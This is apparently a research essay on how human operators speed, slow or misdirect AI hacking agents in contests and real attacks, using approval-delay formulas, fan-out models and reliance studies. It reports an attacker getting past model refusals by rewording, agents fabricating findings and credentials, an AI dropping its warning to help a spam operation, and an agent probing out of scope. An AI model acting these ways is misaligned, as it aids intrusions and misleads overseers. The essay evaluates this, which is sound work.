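With suitable puzzles, the comparison would be cheap to run. An organiser could give every team the same agent on the same model, then run that agent alone ten times on each puzzle, under the same limits on time and attempts. By Tang and colleagues' figures, running Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 on all 17 puzzles, with up to three attempts at each, cost about $57 and took about four hours. Ten solo runs of the whole contest would have cost less than $600.

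## Interruption: approvals, relayed commands and waiting for the operator

An agent makes no progress while it waits for an operator to approve its next step or type in its next command. If the task has a deadline, enough waiting will make the agent run out of time on a task it would otherwise have completed, even if every decision the operator makes is correct.

Suppose an agent needs w minutes of work to finish a task and stops k times for its operator, who takes d minutes on average to respond. It meets a deadline of D minutes only if

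w + kd ≤ D

An agent that needs six hours to complete an eight-hour test has two hours to spare. If it stops 40 times to wait for the operator, the responses can average up to three minutes each. At four minutes each, the run would need eight hours and 40 minutes, so the agent would run out of time even if every response were correct.

The same delay would not affect an agent that needed only two hours of work, or one with a token cap and no time limit. Delay therefore raises the loss rate only when runs would have finished close to the time limit. In long contests there may be few such runs. Claude captured nearly all its flags in the first hour of the technology companies' contest, so with an hour's delay it would probably have lost few or none.

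Sometimes the longest wait matters more than the total waiting time. If a login session on the target expires after 15 idle minutes, it will survive 40 two-minute waits but not a single 20-minute one. The agent may then have to repeat earlier work, or may have no way back in, so the operator cannot always safely do nothing.

A wait of fixed length slows a fast agent proportionally more than a slow one. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, a paper by the developers of the CAI framework, reports average times on a set of web puzzles that add up to about nine minutes for CAI and almost nine hours for people. One ten-minute wait would more than double CAI's total but add only about 2% to the human total.

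### A start 32 minutes late

Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) describes a delay in launching Claude for Hack The Box's 2025 contest between AI agents and human teams. The researcher responsible for the launch was moving into a new apartment and started Claude 32 minutes late. The contest lasted more than a day, but the ranking depended partly on speed. Claude finished 30th of 161 teams and fourth of the eight AI teams. Anthropic calculated that with an on-time start it would have placed 22nd overall and first among the AI teams.

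Claude solved 19 of the 20 puzzles, and the recalculation changes only when it solved them. The late start therefore lowered its rank by eight places but did not reduce the number of flags it captured. Human direction did not cause this delay, but 32 minutes of unanswered approval requests could have had the same effect. Once it had started, Claude needed no further help.

Anthropic also found that Claude's score at picoCTF in 2025 rose most slowly while a researcher was typing puzzle details into a chat window and discussing them with the model. It rose much faster when Claude could use a standard set of security tools directly. Because the manual relay and the tool access changed together, we can't tell how much of the difference came from each.

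### Two versions of PentestGPT

Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, compared an old version of PentestGPT that needs a human relay with a new autonomous version. In the old one, the operator did not choose actions, correct the model or change its plan. It used Kimi K2.5, a model with downloadable weights. The autonomous version used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Both attacked the same three practice machines:

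| Target | Relay version | Autonomous version | Time, relay version | Time, autonomous version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2 | Solved 5 of 5 | Solved 3 of 3 | Not compared here | 2 to 12 minutes |
| Bob | Solved 0 of 1 (7 of 14 steps) | Solved 3 of 3 | 156 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Tr0ll | Solved 0 of 2 (9 and 7 of 14 steps) | Solved 3 of 3 | 68 minutes | 21 minutes |

The times for Bob and Tr0ll are averages. The relay version's times include only the model's reasoning, not the time the operator spent running commands, so the real difference was larger.

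The more autonomous conditions did better in the table, but Lovelace and colleagues do not attribute the difference to autonomy. The model, harness, memory system and method of running commands all changed along with the degree of autonomy, and the stronger model ran only in the newer harness. Each condition had between one and five runs. The models may also have seen public walkthroughs of the three machines in training.

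The transcripts are another reason to doubt that waiting caused the failures. The relay version's three failed runs ended because the agent had stopped making progress, not because it ran out of time. In each run, it kept trying variations of a failing approach, although it had already found information that pointed to a different one. A faster relay would not have fixed that, but an operator allowed to suggest a different approach might have.

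Relaying can lose information as well as time. When a step needed a graphical interface, the operator described the screen to the model, and a description can easily omit an important detail.

To measure how much waiting lowers an agent's performance, evaluators could run one agent with one model and have software, instead of a person, approve every request after zero, one or ten minutes. Any difference in performance between the three groups of runs would come from the delay alone.

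### How many agents one person can serve

Waiting gets worse when one operator runs several agents. Robotics researchers worked on this problem long before language-model agents existed. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, imagined a simple robot that travels in the direction its user sets until it hits an obstacle, then stops and waits. They called the time a robot can usefully work unattended its neglect time, and the attention it then needs its interaction effort. With N minutes of neglect time and I minutes of attention, the number of robots that one person can serve, which they called fan-out, is

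(N + I) / I

Olsen and Wood developed ways to measure this number in *Fan-out*. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) wrote it in the equivalent form N/I + 1. The 1 is the robot the operator is looking after, and N/I is the number of others the operator can look after during that robot's neglect time.

If hacking agents each work for 20 minutes and then need five minutes of attention, the formula gives (20 + 5) / 5 = 5 agents. The operator attends to all five in 25 minutes, returning to each one just as it stops. A sixth agent lengthens the round to 30 minutes, so every agent waits five minutes for its turn. Each agent then works for 40 minutes an hour instead of 48, and the six together do the same amount of work as five did.

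Now suppose each agent needs six hours of work within an eight-hour limit. With five agents, each gets six hours and 24 minutes, and all five finish. With six agents sharing the operator equally, each gets five hours and 20 minutes and none finish, so the operator would do better to ignore the sixth agent.

Five is an upper limit that assumes perfect timing. Agents really stop at irregular moments, so two may need help at once while at other times nobody does. The table compares the regular schedule with a standard queueing model in which working and attention times vary randomly around the same averages of 20 and five minutes:

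| Agents | Wait per stop, regular | Wait per stop, irregular | Agents working at once, regular | Agents working at once, irregular | Operator busy, irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 minutes | 4 minutes | 3.2 | 2.8 | 69% |
| 5 | 0 minutes | 6 minutes | 4.0 | 3.2 | 80% |
| 6 | 5 minutes | 9 minutes | 4.0 | 3.5 | 88% |

With irregular stops, a queue forms well before the sixth agent is added. Adding that agent still increases the total work done a little, but every agent waits longer, and the gain is not worth the longer waits if each agent has its own deadline.

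People also add delays. Crandall and colleagues note that a robot's performance can keep falling while its operator works out what has happened, and they mention in passing that human interaction can itself lower performance. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) studied people supervising four simulated drones. They distinguished the time a drone waits in a queue, the time it waits while the operator decides what to do, and the time before the operator notices that it needs help. Accounting for these delays cut the number of drones one person was predicted to handle by up to 67%, mostly because operators failed to notice problems. Even in a highly automated system that called on the operator only for exceptions, the number fell by 36%.

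Their revised formula is N / (I + W) + 1, where W is the waiting time outside the interaction. If agents in the example wait five minutes before the operator notices them, the limit falls from five to three. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the irregular case above, the fifth agent takes the operator past that level. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) found that the two most common versions of the formula overestimate how many robots people manage.

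Agents with similar solo success rates can need different amounts of an operator's attention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

### How often people step in

The best data on approvals and interruptions come from Claude Code, where people mostly write software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Experienced users seem to stop checking every action and instead watch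 for trouble, much as the successful hybrid teams at CSAW stepped in selectively.

About a third of interruptions (32%) supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. On complex tasks, however, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while 12% of stops were requests for missing credentials or access and 11% were requests for approval or confirmation. An agent may be unable to continue without credentials, but it could often choose an approach by itself. How much an operator delays an agent therefore depends partly on how often its developers have designed it to ask. (Claude also classified these reasons, and Anthropic could not check the underlying conversations by hand.)

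The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. If the operator also needs 45 seconds to read the result and reply, the attention formula gives two agents per person. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. If the operator needs five minutes after each of these turns, one person could supervise ten such agents.

Most approval requests don't change what the agent does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of Claude's plans. If a run had 200 approval requests at that rate and each took the operator half a minute, the agent would lose 100 minutes, 97 of them on actions it would have taken anyway. The six rejections may still be worth the delay if they prevent serious damage. But an operator who is short of time would probably change more by reviewing plans than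 by approving individual actions.

In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking users by default to approve each action on most individual and team plans. An automated check blocked risky actions instead. Among business customers, people using this mode completed about 25% more code submissions. Users could choose the mode, so the more productive ones may have been more likely to adopt it. Anthropic's own staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, but better models could explain both changes.

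Waiting matters much less in many other jobs. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, often because they did background work that would take a person far longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Stopping that often may suit an agent preparing insurance paperwork, but it would waste valuable time in a timed hacking contest.

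### Approvals in a real campaign

Real attackers have also used human approval. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets and approved major steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to exploitation, using stolen credentials and deciding what data to take. Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. At the operation's peak, the agent made several requests a second, too many for a person to approve each one.

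In one example phase, the agent worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. The attention formula gives 31 agents per operator for the shortest times and 25 for the longest. In a later phase, the agent worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes, which gives 25 and 19. On these figures, one or two people could have supervised attacks on all 30 targets at once.

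That is probably too optimistic, because Anthropic also estimates that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. If that share roughly reflects time, each operator could have served only five to ten agents. The examples may leave out the work of choosing targets, setting up the system and checking results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up findings, such as credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check what it reported.

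The published times also don't include how long the agent waited before anyone looked at a request. An approval that takes two minutes can delay an agent all night if the operator is asleep. The report has no comparable campaign without approvals, so it can't show whether they reduced the number of successful intrusions.

### Whether interruptions harm later reasoning

A pause alone should not affect the model's reasoning, because a language model doesn't run between calls and receives the same text whether the operator replies after a second or an hour. The risk comes from changes on the target during the wait and from what the operator adds to the conversation.

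Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted models in the middle of mathematics and programming problems. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when new information arrived late in the reasoning. In about 80% of the resulting errors, the model had failed to check and incorporate the update. Telling a model to hurry, as an operator might when much of the time limit has passed, also caused errors on harder problems, mostly because the model abandoned its reasoning and immediately gave a wrong answer.

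Adding a short instruction to the new information removed the problem on the easier mathematics tests and reduced it on harder ones. The experiments used mostly small open models and single questions, and interrupted the model mid-reasoning. A hacking agent can instead receive an operator's message between steps, which may be less disruptive.

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested agents on 165 web tasks, such as shopping and managing software projects. In one version, the user began with an incomplete request and supplied the missing requirement 60% of the way through. The researchers compared each run with a matching run in which that message never came. This pairing gives rough rescue and loss rates:

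| Model | Succeeded without the message | Lost after the message | Failed without the message | Rescued by the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 | 1 (5%) | 143 | 70 (49%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 4 (18%) | 143 | 55 (38%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 3 (21%) | 151 | 52 (34%) |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 2 (14%) | 151 | 32 (21%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 | 5 (26%) | 146 | 35 (24%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 14 | 5 (36%) | 151 | 27 (18%) |

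Each model lost at most five of 165 tasks, and Zou and colleagues call these losses rare. But few runs succeeded without the missing requirement, and among those the loss rate ranged from 5% to 36%. Some of these losses may be chance, because an agent can fail a task on one attempt and complete it on another. On the tasks it lost, Sonnet also took about 22 more actions than in the matching uninterrupted runs.

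The rescues are weak evidence about interruptions in general, because the researchers made sure that every message contained something the agent needed. An operator's message might contain nothing useful, and it could then cause a loss but not a rescue.

No published study appears to have tested hacking agents this way. The web tasks allowed about 30 model calls, while a hacking run can last for hours. A longer run gives an agent more time to recover from a badly timed message, but also more earlier findings to lose track of.

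## Misdirection: poor instructions, wrong leads and agents that follow them

An operator who answers every request immediately can still lower an agent's score by giving bad instructions. An instruction can omit something the agent needs, such as a fact about the target or a condition the result must meet. It can also name the wrong target or rest on a mistaken theory of how a puzzle works. If the operator keeps repeating a failed request, failed attempts fill the agent's working memory, which is the limited amount of text the model can read at once.

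These faults can occur in the opening instructions as well as in later messages, although only the later messages count as human direction.

### What contestants typed

In the student contest that Tang and colleagues studied, 38 people sent the chat assistant 2,299 logged messages. Beforehand, 80% of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error, and about 60% expected to refine answers with it or ask it to check their ideas. In practice, they delegated most often. Delegation had a prevalence of 38% in the logs, compared with an average of 16% for refining answers together, seeking confirmation and rejecting suggestions. Participants most commonly pasted in the whole puzzle and asked the AI to solve it.

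People who had often used AI on security puzzles succeeded in 62% of episodes (tasks that a user gave the AI), compared with 27% for inexperienced users. The experienced users used deliberate prompting methods far more often, such as working through a puzzle in steps, and ran into fewer AI errors. Of the refusals, 91% occurred in the logs of inexperienced users. Of the 1,430 prompts graded for quality, 38% were low, meaning they gave the AI little or no information, context or limits.

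The 35-point gap probably overstates the effect of the prompts. Participants rated their own experience, one person coded all the logs, and people who are used to AI may also be better at the puzzles. The success rates also leave out a third of the episodes that ended, because the coder couldn't determine their outcome.

Delegating a whole puzzle was not in itself a mistake, since high-scoring teams often did so early on and then split the harder puzzles into smaller tasks. Low-scoring teams started with specific questions and ended with broad ones. The developers of the best autonomous agent in the contest also simply told it to solve the challenge. It did well because it could gather the missing context itself, whereas a chat assistant depended much more on what the contestant typed.

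Some of the weakest teams delegated the same puzzle repeatedly. Among them, 23% of whole-puzzle delegations were immediately followed by another attempt at the same puzzle, usually in the same conversation and with nothing added. Tang and colleagues compare this to playing a slot machine and report a success rate of 13%, about half the rate for inexperienced users in general. However, their appendix defines the same figure as the share of repeats that coincided with failure, which would make repeating look fairly successful, so the figure is poor evidence of whether repeating worked.

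Repeating an attempt can make sense if each one starts in a new conversation. At a 27% success rate, three independent attempts would succeed at least once 61% of the time. But attempts in the same conversation aren't independent, because the model's input includes its earlier failures. Some inexperienced users kept one conversation for most of the contest and used it for several puzzles, although the researchers had told them not to.

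### Agents get stuck without help

The person who wrote the contest's puzzles reviewed six logs from human teams and nine from autonomous agents. On hard puzzles, contestants with little security knowledge gave the AI too little context and then kept refining a solution that could never work. The agents' logs showed the same pattern. On a programming puzzle, Claude Code misunderstood the description and rewrote the same faulty solution until it ran out of time. Agents running on the weaker Haiku 3.5 often reread the puzzle and started over, discarding their progress.

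An operator causes a loss only by leading the agent away from a path that would have worked, or by keeping it on a bad one that it would have abandoned. When a team follows a wrong path, the operator hasn't necessarily caused a loss, because the agent might have taken the same path alone.

The reviewer also compared people and agents on the same three puzzles. Contestants who only pasted in the puzzle text did no better than the autonomous agents. Those who added pointed questions got better suggestions, and one team solved the whole first part of the hardest puzzle, getting further than any agent. But Tang and colleagues had picked puzzles that three of the four agent harnesses failed, so the comparison could show where human help improved results but hardly any cases where it made them worse.

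### Instructions with parts missing

In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the harm caused by omissions in instructions. In one of their examples, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks an agent to make it retry payments that time out. The payment records show that most of these payments had gone through, so an agent that follows the request exactly will charge customers twice.

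The researchers built 64 software and research tasks like this, each with five requirements that an agent could work out from the project's files or by running experiments. In one condition, the opening instruction stated all five. In the other, a simulated user with a partial and sometimes mistaken understanding of the task gave the instruction, which never covered more than two. The agent could then submit up to four times, and after each failure the user described what had gone wrong.

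| Model | Full instruction, one submission | Partial instruction, first submission | Partial instruction, after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 11% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61% | 3% | 23% |
| Kimi K3 | 75% | 22% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81% | 25% | 61% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81% | 28% | 63% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78% | 11% | 31% |

The figures are the share of tasks in which the agent met all five requirements. All eight leading models lost between 53 and 67 percentage points on the first submission. These losses partly reflect the design of the tasks, which Liu and colleagues built to hide requirements, but omissions are common in real work too. In 100 real coding sessions, 56% of opening instructions left out something that later proved necessary. The agent could have inferred about half of the useful requirements that users added later.

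Making the agents write a plan first lowered DeepSeek's success rate from 25% to 22% and Kimi's from 22% to 17%, because the agents often stopped exploring early and planned with an incomplete understanding of the task. An operator who reviews such a plan will notice a missing requirement only if they already know about it.

This kind of omission should matter less in a hacking contest, where everyone knows the only requirement is to capture the flag. An authorised penetration test has many more requirements, including limits on scope and damage and standards of evidence. Liu and colleagues found that models did worst when breaking a requirement produced no visible error. With partial instructions, they earned 56% to 81% of their full-instruction score on software tasks, where a test run often exposes the mistake, but only 30% to 66% on research tasks, where it usually doesn't. Scope limits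 resemble the research tasks, since an agent can probe a forbidden machine without causing any error. Vague instructions could therefore make an agent break more rules without changing its number of findings.

### Why an agent follows a wrong lead

Developers train models to do what users ask, and usually reward answers that people rate highly. This makes models useful, but they also tend to comply when the user is wrong. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of this by giving the same models the same partial instructions under two sets of standing orders. One told the model to treat the user's instruction as the complete specification, and the other told it to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed. Models told to treat the instruction as complete met 16 to 34 percentage points fewer of the requirements on the first submission. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model in Yu and colleagues'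 penetration-testing trial, met 50% of the requirements under these orders and 66% under the other set.

An agent may also adopt a user's false belief. Liu and colleagues audited 100 failed runs and found 10 in which the agent relied on a user's false belief that the project's records contradicted. In another 25, the agent replaced a documented rule with one of its own. Agents went wrong by following their own ideas more often than the user's, although this comparison depends on how many tasks included a false user belief.

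In 2026, Talos, Cisco's security research group, found a clear example in a criminal's chat logs. An AI system helping with a bulk-mail operation warned that the recipients had never signed up. The operator claimed, without proof, that they were former users. The AI then reversed its assessment and made up an innocent explanation for the file names that had pointed to other sources. In Yu and colleagues' trial, an agent similarly took an operator's choice of target as permission to go out of scope. Both models had contrary evidence but gave more weight to what the operator had said.

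Judging by the coding, deference was not the main problem in Tang and colleagues' logs. The coder marked 214 errors of logic, 182 fabrications and 66 cases of overconfidence or flattery. But most of these users gave the model the puzzle without suggesting a theory, so it had few chances to defer to a false one.

### Tasks that arrive in pieces

Models also do worse when they receive the same information over several messages rather than all at once. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems into small facts. A simulated user then revealed at most one fact per message. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, average performance was 90% with the full information at once and 65% with it spread over several messages. The relative drop,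 averaged task by task, was 39%.

When the researchers put all the fragments into one message as a list, models kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording didn't cause the drop. When the fragments came in separate messages, models could still give good answers. Scores in the best 10% of attempts fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. Splitting a task into two messages was enough to widen the gap.

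According to Laban and Hayashi, models fill the gaps with assumptions, propose a full solution too early and then keep relying on it after new facts contradict it. Reasoning models did no better. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the performance loss to a mismatch between what users express and what models infer, rather than to a lack of ability, and reports that rewriting the user's messages recovers much of it.

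Restating everything helps as well, but not completely:

| How GPT-4o received the task | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete instruction at the start | 93.0 |
| One fact per message | 59.1 |
| One fact per message, repeating all earlier facts each time | 65.3 |
| One fact per message, with everything restated at the end | 76.6 |

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran a similar test and found that more recent models also lost points. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. To test whether a model's own earlier replies were part of the problem, they replayed each conversation with the same user messages but replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

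On tasks marked right or wrong, clearing the history turned 303 of 595 failed conversations (51%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones (15%) into failures, a net gain of about six percentage points. At those rates, the break-even formula implies that clearing the history would do net harm if a model already succeeded more than 78% of the time. Some of the changes in both directions must be due to chance, because models sometimes give a different answer when they try again. But in a check on 40 conversations with one model, clearing the history beat trying again with the history intact by 36 points.

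The effect also depended on the task. Clearing the history raised scores by 22 points when the model had to call software tools and lowered them by 13 points when it had to write code. A hacking agent does both, and its earlier messages contain discoveries as well as mistakes. The model in these tests also had no way to find the missing facts itself, but a hacking agent can often find them by examining its target.

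### Vague prompts and 14 companies

OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026, describes an attacker who gave poor instructions and succeeded anyway. The attacker had copied Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex onto a hacked server. The server's owner noticed the break-in, saved the attacker's files and passed them to the researchers, who recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions. The files documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

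The attacker's prompts were mostly vague and showed little skill, and some were only two words long, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). Claude did most of the work, including looking for weaknesses, choosing how to exploit them and collecting the data. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least one generation behind the best models of the time. Their safeguards rarely interfered, with ten policy violations in all the sessions, and the attacker could usually get past a refusal by rewording the request.

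The case shows that an operator can do serious damage with poor instructions. Those instructions may still have lowered the agents' performance, but a count of breaches is not a success rate, and nobody ran the same agents against the same companies with a better operator or with none. The attacker also had an easier goal than stealing a particular file from a particular company, because someone who will accept any vulnerable company can let the agent choose the targets and ignore failed attempts.

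The results were worse when the task needed more than technical work. Claude estimated what the stolen data was worth and suggested ways to profit from it, but the logs contain no confirmation that the attacker made any money. An agent that fills the gaps in a hacking task also won't necessarily protect its operator from other mistakes. The attacker asked Claude to edit a résumé that included the attacker's full name, and later revealed a home IP address.

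Talos reached a less alarming conclusion about novices from a larger set of criminals' logs. Unskilled users could build working malicious tools, but the tools had limited functions and the users struggled to improve them. Skilled users produced much more sophisticated ones. The bulk-mail operator often specified only the result and left the rest to the AI. The operation's system for proving to mail providers who sent a message was broken throughout the recorded period, and many sessions were spent repairing faults that the AI had introduced. Those logs mostly concern building and maintaining software over a long period, where omissions accumulate. A break-in is a shorter job with a clearer test of success, which may be why vague prompts were enough for the attacker in the OALABS case.

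### Vague goals, wrong leads and stronger agents

In principle, a vague goal should do a capable agent less harm than a specific wrong lead, which can steer the agent away from something it would have found. An operator who asks only for a result leaves the agent to work almost alone. Sperisen and colleagues' agents solved every one of RAND's challenges from prompts with no meaningful security knowledge.

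Suppose an agent working alone picks the right route into a network 70% of the time and has time to try only one. Its operator suggests a route that is right half the time. If the agent always obeys, its success rate falls by 20 points to 50%. An agent that picks the right route only 30% of the time would gain 20 points from the same advice. If an agent always obeys, advice of fixed quality becomes more harmful as the agent improves. If the agent checks the suggestion and drops it when the evidence is against it, bad advice wastes only the time spent checking.

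Whether stronger agents lose less performance to poor instructions therefore depends on whether they are also better at questioning them, and the evidence is mixed. Of the five models in Li and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least performance when a task arrived in pieces, but it met all the requirements in only 3% of Liu and colleagues' tasks when the first instruction was partial. In that study, a model's score with full instructions was a poor guide to its score with partial ones. GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3 scored 69% and 75% with full instructions, but 5% and 22% with partial ones.

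One model's lead over another can also shrink during a conversation. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test based on real patients' questions, GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 17 points on the first question but by only 8.8 points two questions later. Follow-up questions may be harder, which could explain some of that change.

None of these experiments compares a vague goal with a specific wrong one on hacking tasks. Evaluators could make this comparison by running one agent many times on the same puzzles and sending it a scripted message partway through that contains a correct lead, a wrong lead or nothing useful. Some runs would get no message. Repeating the experiment with a stronger model in the same harness would show whether the damage from wrong leads shrinks as agents improve.

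## Distrust and misplaced trust in the agent

An operator who gives good instructions and answers promptly still has to decide when to believe the agent. Under-reliance means rejecting or abandoning an agent that was right, and over-reliance means accepting one that was wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a paper on searching for information with chatbots, defines the terms this way for single answers. In a hacking run, an operator under-relies by overruling a command that would have worked or stopping a run that was about to succeed. An operator over-relies by reporting a finding the agent made up or believing the agent when it wrongly concludes that nothing is left to try.

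*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces concern about over-reliance to research on automation, starting with Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation." Bainbridge argued that when a machine takes over routine work, people are left to supervise it without the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later studies found that people monitor reliable machines less closely and may accept a recommendation instead of looking for evidence themselves.

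In an influential 2015 study of under-reliance, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. But Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that people can also prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's.

The same operator can reject the agent's correct steps and approve its wrong ones. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews evidence that people discount an algorithm's accurate recommendations and rely on its inaccurate ones. Changing how much operators trust the agent would therefore reduce one error and increase the other. To reduce both, operators have to get better at telling which of the agent's steps are wrong.

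### When overruling the agent helps

Suppose an operator overrules the agent on a share f of its steps. On those steps, the agent's own choice would have worked with probability g, and the operator's alternative works with probability q. The share of steps that work then changes by

f(q − g)

Overruling helps only if q is greater than g. The formula doesn't include either party's success rate over the whole run, so a weak hacker can improve a strong agent's results by overruling it only where it is likely to be wrong.

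An operator who is right fairly often can also make the results worse. Take an agent that is right on 90 of 100 steps, and an operator who overrules 20 of them:

| Steps overruled | Number | Agent's choice would have worked | Operator's alternative works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent was wrong | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Agent was right | 14 | 14 | 7 |
| Total | 20 | 14 (70%) | 12 (60%) |

This operator catches six of the agent's ten errors and offers alternatives that work 60% of the time. The operator's objections are also three times as likely as random ones to fall on an error. But the number of working steps drops from 90 to 88, because the agent makes so few errors that most of the objections are to steps it had right. If the agent were right on only 60 steps, an operator with the same habits would add about 15 working steps.

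Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this condition on bail judges in a large American city. An algorithm recommended whether to release each defendant before trial, and the judges could overrule it. The researchers compared each judge's rate of pretrial misconduct, such as missed court dates and new arrests, with the rate the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same share of defendants. Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. Of the judges, 90% did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. (Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done, so the researchers had to estimate it, but several methods gave similar results.)

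The better judges had about as many years of experience as the weaker ones and overruled the algorithm about as often, for similar-looking defendants, but they seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. An operator who sees an agent blunder and then starts overruling its sound steps would make a similar mistake.

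Some people are good at judging when to override a tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child-abuse hotline with the help of a risk score. The staff followed the score less often when the tool displayed it incorrectly, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

Both groups were judging single cases. *Q-OIL* (2026) studied a situation closer to that of an operator interrupting an agent during a task. Eight people corrected simulated robots that were still learning three tasks, over about 2,000 attempts. The person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, so a large minority brought no improvement, even though the robots were not fully trained. People would presumably have had less to improve with a more capable robot.

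### Falling trust and few rejected commands

After the student competition that Tang and colleagues studied, contestants trusted the AI's output less, especially those who knew most about hacking puzzles. Their expectations of how many puzzles it could solve also fell, by 0.47 on the survey's measure. They complained of faulty reasoning, made-up facts, code that didn't work and refusals. Still, 44% planned to use AI for security work, while the others were reluctant.

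That may have been a fair judgment of the chat assistant they had used, but not of what the underlying model could do. An autonomous agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model the contestants could also choose, outscored all but one of the human teams. A contestant who gave up on AI after this experience would rely too little on such an agent.

Contestants showed little of this distrust when handling commands. Before the contest, 41% expected to reject some of the AI's suggestions, and most said they preferred to understand code or commands before running them. In the logs, they rejected under 1% of suggested commands after review. After the AI suggested a command, they returned its output in a median of 23 seconds. When the AI proposed next steps and they simply agreed, the median was 14 seconds.

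The 1% figure depends on the method of counting. The coder marked 23 rejections and 520 suggestions of code or commands, which gives 4.4%. The paper generally reports the median rate across participants, so a few people may have done most of the rejecting. Contestants rejected ideas more readily than commands, and the coder marked 94 cases in which someone asked for several suggestions and rejected some. But by either count, contestants ran nearly every command they received.

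Running a command without much thought isn't necessarily over-reliance, because it is often the quickest way to check the command, and a failed one may waste only a few seconds in a contest. A novice who doubts a command may also have nothing better to try, whereas a bail judge who disagrees with a recommendation to release can detain the defendant. The researchers measured trust only before and after the contest, so the surveys can't show that contestants distrusted the AI while they were running its commands.

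The logs also can't show whether the 23 rejections were right. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) says about oversight generally that a record of approvals and rejections doesn't show whether the reviewer could tell good work from bad.

More experienced testers report being more careful. In Yu and colleagues' survey, 74.8% of AI users said they substantially verified its output before basing further tests on it. That figure probably overstates how much testers check, given how far Tang and colleagues' contestants departed from their own plans.

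In Yu and colleagues' trial, only 40 of the operators' 1,131 interventions pointed out an error by the agent, which stayed on its current path after 32 of them. Across all interventions, 351 led the agent to switch paths. Operators who doubted a plan may have named another target instead of arguing. The override condition applies to these decisions too, but nobody measured whether the new paths were better than the ones the agent left.

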